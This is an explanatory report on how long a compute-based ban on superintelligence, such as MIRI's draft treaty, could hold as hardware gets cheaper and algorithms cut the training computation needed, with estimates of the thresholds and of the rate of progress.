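# How long a compute-based ban on superintelligence can hold as hardware and algorithms improve

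## What a compute-based ban limits, and why the limit weakens

A compute-based ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans by limiting the computation used to train AI models. ("Compute" means computation or the hardware that supplies it.) Supporters of a ban believe nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control, and they want to postpone building one until somebody does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They think the halt may have to last decades. Unless something stops them, researchers will find ways to train equally capable models with less computation during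 that time, and chipmakers will sell computation more cheaply. A fixed limit will therefore become less effective over the years, and anyone planning a ban has to estimate how long it will hold.

### Training, inference and the units

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network. Training sets the weights by passing data through the network, scoring the output, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeating the cycle an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

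Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips on which most AI runs) to train, but only a few to run. So a government can restrain a dangerous model much more easily before it exists than afterwards. Once training ends, the model's weights are a file that anyone can copy, and no state can easily prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

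One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The total FLOP in a training run measures the size of the run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. For example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion FLOP each second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

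Since chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues convert them all to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Chips also run faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, which would let developers make a run look smaller. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

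### Why regulators count computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to ban dangerous capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Legislators in the European Union faced the same problem. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the official reasoning behind the EU's AI Act, says that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only after its release. Developers can, however, estimate the amount of computation in FLOP before training begins, once they have decided the model's size and the quantity of data.

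That estimate is useful because of scaling laws, which are experimental findings that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's trade secrets. They also point out that a developer who avoids a threshold by using less computation will usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

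AI chips are also easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, because they are physical objects that can't be easily copied and shared. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that outsiders can detect large-scale training because it uses thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and a few firms dominate the key steps in making them.

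Computation is still a crude measure. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building superintelligence, calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is very capable in its one domain but took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and generally basing final restrictions on better measures. A ban relies on compute far more than they recommend. Scher and colleagues accept the crudeness because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and a cap set too high could fail irreversibly.

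*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, defines the forbidden system by what it can do instead of by compute, for instance match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their summary contains no FLOP figure. This definition has the advantage of not going out of date when algorithms improve, but the firmest evidence that a model meets it comes from testing the model once it exists. The bill provides for supervising the destruction of a superintelligence, but that is when, on Barnett's argument, verified deletion is hardest. The bill partly addresses this problem by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

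### A training cap and a cluster limit

A workable ban needs two separate limits. The training cap is a number of FLOP that no training run may exceed. The cluster limit is a speed: the largest set of connected chips that anyone may hold without registration and monitoring. Simple arithmetic connects them:

time to reach the cap = cap in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice)

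The MIRI draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP and limits unregistered clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs advance approval and must accept monitoring. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100, 16 of these chips running at half their theoretical speed deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Somebody with a lawful, unregistered cluster could therefore break the approval rule unseen in a little over a week, but would need two years to exceed the training cap.

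Neither limit would be enough alone. Large data centres stay lawful under the draft so that people can go on using existing AI models, and a facility with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Only the cap can constrain a facility like that, and it needs inspectors to check what the chips are doing. Outside the registered facilities, no inspectors enforce the cap, so the draft has to rely on small clusters being slow. To prevent people from splitting a large cluster on paper, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they sit in one place, share links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly on a task over a network.

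A cluster at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which deters violators but does not stop them. A halt meant to last decades gives a patient violator time for several such runs. A less patient one can hide more chips, and 160 H100-equivalents, ten times the limit, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. Scher and colleagues allow that the limit might have to drop to 8, which would double the time to four years. They also expect small clusters to be difficult to find, so each cut in the limit makes enforcement harder.

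### The thresholds compared

Two other proposals contain hard caps. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) drafts a treaty with a "Moratorium Threshold" for prohibited systems and a lower "Danger Threshold" for regulated ones. Aguirre proposes one cap on the total computation behind any model's output and another on how fast a model may run. Two thresholds already in law impose duties without banning any models. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which gives its provider extra duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires its developer to publish information and report serious incidents.

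| Text | Where duties begin | Where prohibition begins |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty draft, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP: developer must show safeguards | 10^24 FLOP |
| Aguirre, proposal, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s: reporting | 10^27 FLOP in total, or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), treaty draft, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring; more than 16 H100-equivalents: registration and monitoring | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model |
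| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP: notification, testing, risk mitigation, incident reports | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations: transparency and incident reports | None |

The totals are not strictly comparable. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft counts 16-bit ones. SB 53 and the EU's Recital 111 include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, since in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the total. These differences in counting matter little compared with the differences between rows.

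Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's because the two serve different purposes. Aguirre wants a backstop against runaway superintelligence, with strict legal liability and licensing to manage powerful systems below the cap. No model trained by March 2025 had reached it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI set their cap, 10^24 FLOP, below the computation used to train models that people were already using, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly to allow for future improvements in algorithms. Miotti had chosen the same cap two years earlier, when it was a stricter limit because developers could not yet get as capable a model from the same computation.

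All five texts anticipate revision, though not in the same direction. Miotti provides for a review at least once a year, reasoning that dangerous systems will need less computing over time. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes yearly recommendations to the legislature on updating the definitions, starting in January 2027. A cap meant to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach has to come down as methods improve, but a reporting threshold can reasonably go up. The EU, for example, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a figure meant to single out those models may have to grow as they do.

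### What has to stay true

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, states two conditions for a training cap to work. Training an advanced model must require a large cluster that the authorities monitor, because otherwise violators can exceed the cap unnoticed. Any model that people can train below the cap must also be harmless, or the ban fails even if everyone obeys it.

Cheaper chips make large runs easier to hide. They don't change the cap or make a lawful cluster more powerful, since the limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to total computing speed, however many chips supply it. But they let more people afford to exceed the limit, with smaller and less conspicuous equipment. Aguirre cites evidence that the cost of a given level of performance has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $84,000 after five years. If the limit stayed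 fixed, more and more owners would have to be registered, and Aguirre expects that the system would eventually cover single GPUs. Raising the limit to spare those owners would shorten the two years.

Decentralised training, in which many separate sites share one run over ordinary internet links, also makes large runs harder to detect, because no single site has to be large.

Other developments make small training runs more dangerous. Models can now improve their answers by computing for longer during inference, so a model trained well under the cap may perform like a bigger one. Barnett notes that this may take so much hardware that only monitored clusters could do it, in which case the authorities could at least look for it there. Anyone who trains an existing model further gets a head start, so MIRI sets a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on that kind of training.

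Algorithmic progress weakens the limit in both ways. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP with present methods. A cap of 10^24 then leaves a hundredfold margin. After a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, a developer can build the system without exceeding the cap. After another hundredfold improvement, the system takes 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 unregistered H100s. A wholly new method of building AI could bring the same reduction all at once, with little warning.

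Governments can respond by lowering the cap, but then they also have to lower the limit on cluster size. For an unregistered cluster to need two years to reach a cap of 10^23 FLOP, the limit would have to be 1.6 H100-equivalents. For a cap of 10^22 FLOP, it would be 0.16. Scher and colleagues consider what happens if the trend continues until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Barnett reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts AI research as well as chips.

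## Estimating how much computation superhuman AI would take

How long a training cap can hold depends first on the margin between the cap and the computation that a dangerous system needs. The margin is easiest to express in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

margin = log10(FLOP a dangerous system needs with current methods ÷ training cap in FLOP)

Nobody knows how much computation superhuman AI would take, and guesses run from about 10^20 to 10^28 FLOP. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves a margin of four orders of magnitude if the requirement is 10^28, but if 10^23 is enough, the ban fails from the start because the cap allows that much computation.

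### Why scaling laws do not settle it

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that relate a language model's prediction error to the computation used in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that came next. Companies use these laws to forecast a large model's loss from small experiments.

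In a post explaining the treaty draft's thresholds, MIRI's Technical Governance Team gives two reasons why this method cannot show how much computation superintelligence would take. First, loss does not directly measure what a model can do. A forecaster would have to link it to abilities, for instance by showing that it tracks scores on some benchmark, and then show that the benchmark matches real work, which is notoriously hard. Second, scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving rapidly.

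Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 illustrate the first problem. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the data. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

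Pretraining loss has also become harder to forecast. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster. Extending the earlier trend would have given badly wrong forecasts within months.

OpenAI's chief scientist disagrees about how informative loss is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) considers it the key to understanding progress in AI and wants developers to adopt shared limits that use it. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but adds that he doesn't know what they will be, which a treaty drafter would need to know.

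### The system that a cap has to prevent

It may be more useful to estimate the computation needed to train an AI that could do the work of AI researchers than the computation needed for superintelligence. Such an AI would probably take less computation to train, and it could then find ways to build its successors with less. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise this problem for Pachocki's limits in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models need only more post-training (the later stages, including reinforcement learning) to become superhuman AI researchers, which could most likely build smarter AI without breaking the limit. A cap on FLOP has the same weakness if automated researchers can find methods efficient enough to stay under it.

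Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated AI progress after the arrival of a system that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The simulation holds hardware constant, so the copies can improve only the software. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. They estimate that three years of recent progress equals a thousandfold increase in effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better methods. If the same improvements also cut the computation needed to train a system of fixed ability by a factor of a thousand, a margin of three orders of magnitude would disappear within a year.

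The simulated company has no legal limits, and Davidson and Houlden give it 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million H100-equivalents. They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and that the AI matches a human expert for each FLOP it uses, so the company can run a million human-equivalent researchers. On the same assumptions, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100-equivalents could run about 16, leaving no chips for experiments. The big registered data centres, which the MIRI draft would keep open for running existing models, are a larger danger. Inspectors there would have to ensure that nobody used an automated researcher to improve AI, and MIRI warns that restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people had an automated researcher.

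### What the largest training runs show

The computation a developer used to build a model is an upper bound on the computation needed for that model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

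Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. In his hypothetical example, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have since made training three times as efficient. Matching that model would then take 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap.

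Most of these numbers are rough estimates because companies usually keep the actual figures secret. For some models, Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores. Those estimates cannot show how much computation a given ability takes, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Published totals also usually cover only the final training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total when experiments are included. A violator who copies a known method could skip most of those experiments.

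None of these models gives a firm upper bound for automated AI research, because they do only part of the research work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and research also needs chips for experiments. Such estimates can go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month in October 2026. Outsiders can't easily check how far automation has gone. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic from the inside, but Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

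A reasonable guess is that a system able to automate AI research would take between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP to train with the methods of late 2026. The low end assumes that existing pretrained models are sufficient, as Larsen and colleagues argue, and that some of those models are the size McCandlish described. The high end allows for one more tenfold increase over the largest runs. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that pace developers would go from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP in about 17 months. MIRI's cap is therefore roughly two to four orders of magnitude below what this system would take, unless someone finds a much more efficient way to train it.

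### The human brain as a comparison

The brain is evidence that a much more efficient way exists. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s performs this much computation while a person grows up and becomes an expert:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This happens to equal MIRI's cap, but the brain's speed is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, based on estimates of what the brain's cells do. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put less than a 10% chance on more than 10^21 being necessary. Over 30 years, his main range is 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

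Davidson and Houlden use the middle figure in what they call a "very toy calculation" of how much more efficient training could become. They suppose that the first system to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. Its training would then be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, or two to six given the uncertainty about both numbers. If the system takes 10^26 FLOP instead, the gap falls to two orders of magnitude.

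They don't regard the brain as the limit either. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections that correspond roughly to a model's parameters, but it receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it takes in one a second. A common rule for language models calls for about 20 pieces of data per parameter, which would be two million times as many. They list this and six other possible gains:

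| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
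| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings their total to between 6 and 16. They admit to "a fair amount of guesswork" and call this a massive remaining uncertainty. The total would also far exceed any improvement on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold gain over three years, for matching the early language model GPT-2.

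Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 16 orders of magnitude is for how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. A ban's margin depends instead on how far compute could be cut while ability stays the same, and they think that could be much less. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract all 16 orders of magnitude from 10^28 FLOP and conclude that 10^12 FLOP might be enough.

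### Whether far less could be enough

One commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to produce superintelligence, but gave no derivation. A single H100 at full speed would take 27 hours to do that much computation, and a cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could do it in under two hours. The commenter concluded that such a limit would be very hard to enforce, so a plan should not depend on enforcing it.

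One entry in the table does support a number of that size. Davidson and Houlden calculate that if the data rule for language models also held for brains, a developer could match a brain's performance with four to five orders of magnitude less training compute, which would reduce 10^24 FLOP to between 10^19 and 10^20. They add that brains may follow a completely different rule, so the calculation shows only that 10^20 is hard to exclude.

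There are also good reasons to distrust comparisons with the brain. The 10^24 figure covers running the brain's learning algorithm for one lifetime. It leaves out the evolution that produced that algorithm, and nobody yet knows how to write the algorithm down. Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and software together, whereas AI developers have to work within the constraints of their chips, such as how fast they can access memory. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B have already passed the brain's figure, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither is anything like a superhuman researcher. The brain is therefore better evidence about what some future algorithm might achieve than about what anyone can build now, but a ban that has to last decades needs to allow for future algorithms too.

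### Choosing a cap without knowing the figure

MIRI's team expects the dangerous level of compute to lie above that of the best existing models but can't say how far above, so they set the cap below the frontier as a precaution. They compare this to braking when driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. They worry that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, since AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The cap also allows for algorithms improving during the year or two they expected an agreement to take to come into force.

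The team describes its two thresholds as gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Monitors would check runs above 10^22 FLOP to make sure that developers used only those algorithms. They would not check smaller runs, so the second gamble is that secret research never reduces the computation needed for superintelligence to 10^22 FLOP. The second threshold initially leaves 100 times more margin, but the assumption behind it has to stay true for as long as the ban lasts.

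A still lower cap would protect against more of the possibilities, but it would deprive people of useful and harmless AI and require enforcers to find smaller operations. A 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000 chips. MIRI's team also wanted the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

Another commenter on the post expected officials to resist a cap so far below the thresholds in European and Californian law, but suspected that those thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis. Anthropic has since moved somewhat closer to MIRI's position on reporting rules. It supported California's 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, and McCandlish argued that the higher threshold alone could miss some capable models, as IT之家 reported.

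## Measuring how fast algorithms cut the computation needed

How long MIRI's margin of two to four orders of magnitude lasts depends on how fast better methods reduce the computation needed. Two orders of magnitude would disappear in about 14 months at the fastest published estimate of that rate, and four would last 20 years at one of the slowest.

Researchers state the rate either as a halving time or as a factor per year:

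factor per year = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

If the computation needed halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year and by a factor of ten in 27 months.

### The historical estimate

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' size, training data, date and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. If a newer model predicted text better than an older one with the same size and amount of training data, they attributed the improvement to algorithms. By this measure, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, cites a 2024 study's estimate that the computation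 needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, which is roughly the same range.

Developers were increasing computation and improving algorithms over the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. The equations also assume that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes that this is false and says that correcting for it might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The study covers only pretraining, and it warns against naively applying the result to small compute budgets, because an innovation's value depends on the scale of training.

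### Estimates from benchmark scores

Newer studies measure ability with benchmarks, which also pick up some of the gains from post-training, and they find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

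Here k is the gain in capability from extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe. It was then used to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k was 0.168, the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

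The weak point is k, which was estimated from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations give a factor of 4 or 5 a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he selected the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. He fitted a line to these models, and its slope gave the yearly fall in compute. The average of the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about a 60-fold reduction. The median was 16-fold. Taking other research into account, he expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% confidence interval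 from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Each of these lines passes through only a few models, so one unusual model can produce an absurd slope. At one capability level, Scher's data imply that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. In Ho's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

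Models also differ in efficiency for reasons unrelated to their release dates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models, controlling for each one's developer, release period and training compute. Even so, among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A method that selects record-setting models can easily count some of this variation as progress.

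Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI, and his best guess was that better algorithms, including post-training improvements, cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

### Estimates from the price of using AI

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured how quickly it became cheaper to get a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the amount of text it processed and produced by its price at the time, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices,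 they were left with a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms. On the science test, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models, but only 1.7 for the lowest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this threefold rate as agreeing with the 2024 estimate for pretraining. However, prices reflect the cost of inference, while a ban's margin depends on the compute needed for training. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer, which doesn't reduce training compute and may increase it. The price data therefore don't show how quickly a training cap becomes less effective.

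### Catching up with a model that already exists

Scher's figures measure catch-up progress, the yearly fall in computation needed to match a capability some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities no model has had before. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because a researcher only has to find smaller models that match an earlier one. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well old methods would have worked with far more computation than anyone gave them.

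Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among major developers between early 2023 and early 2025, and 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Yet methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over roughly the same period. Differences in training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their data leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many of the compute figures for leading proprietary models are outside estimates.

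Catching up takes little computation partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% as much computation to train. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model. Developers also use strong models to write training material for weaker ones, and the computation counted for the weaker model similarly leaves out what went into the strong one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, but companies often don't disclose how they trained a model.

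Better data can also make progress look broader than it is. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, whose training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, partly because its developers trained it on similar kinds of questions. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but no benchmark tests this. Ho thinks training aimed at benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks.

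### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

At the rate in the 2024 study, algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements raised the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total was below a factor of 100.

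They then tested whether some inventions become more valuable in larger training runs. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C ÷ f(C), where f(C) is the gain. Earlier studies had generally treated f as a constant. If f grows with C, a developer who uses more computation each year gets a growing benefit from the same invention. A study that tracks efficiency over time will then count that growth as new algorithmic progress.

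The transformer, the network design behind current language models, is an invention of this kind. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023, gave a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the usual balance between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else combined contributed a factor of 2.6.

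The total reduction in computation needed is about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of this reduction, and transformers and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. The gains other than the transformer multiply to about 10-fold. Even if they all came after 2017, that is only 1.5-fold a year.

The measured rate also depends on which old method researchers compare against. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. These models appear to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

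Ho finds the argument plausible but the extrapolation bold. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so a small error in the slope of a curve could become a large one at 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on data and covered no inventions after 2023. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote although training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But Gundlach's paper may understate the effect of scale. It counts mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, while *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites work that found gains of 7 and 20 times, increasing with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better at large scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

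Forethought applied the finding to the MIRI draft, which assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. In a world limited to 10^18 FLOP, algorithms would have produced a total gain of 155-fold, and Forethought calculates that the computation needed would halve about every 13 months instead of every 7. It concludes that a hard cap would work better than people had thought. But Forethought spreads the gain over eight years, while Gundlach spreads it over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58 times a year and a halving time of 18 months.

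MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, and past gains at a fixed amount of computation were larger when that amount was larger. Over the period to 2023, the paper's totals were 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, 155-fold at 10^18 and 3,360-fold at about 10^22, which are equivalent to annual gains by factors of roughly 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1. A developer at the cap already has nearly all of the transformer's advantage and would benefit fully from any new method that works well at 10^24 FLOP. The cap would only stop those advantages from growing further with scale.

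### Progress at a fixed amount of computation

Evidence from after 2023 comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model, about the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model size and the data are fixed, so contestants have to improve the training method. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), treats the competition's starting point as equivalent to the methods of 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that assumption, the computation needed fell about 30-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.6 per year. He estimates that better data and better use of it would add another factor of ten, raising the annual factor to about 2.2, but he had to infer much of this from anecdotal information about GPT-2.

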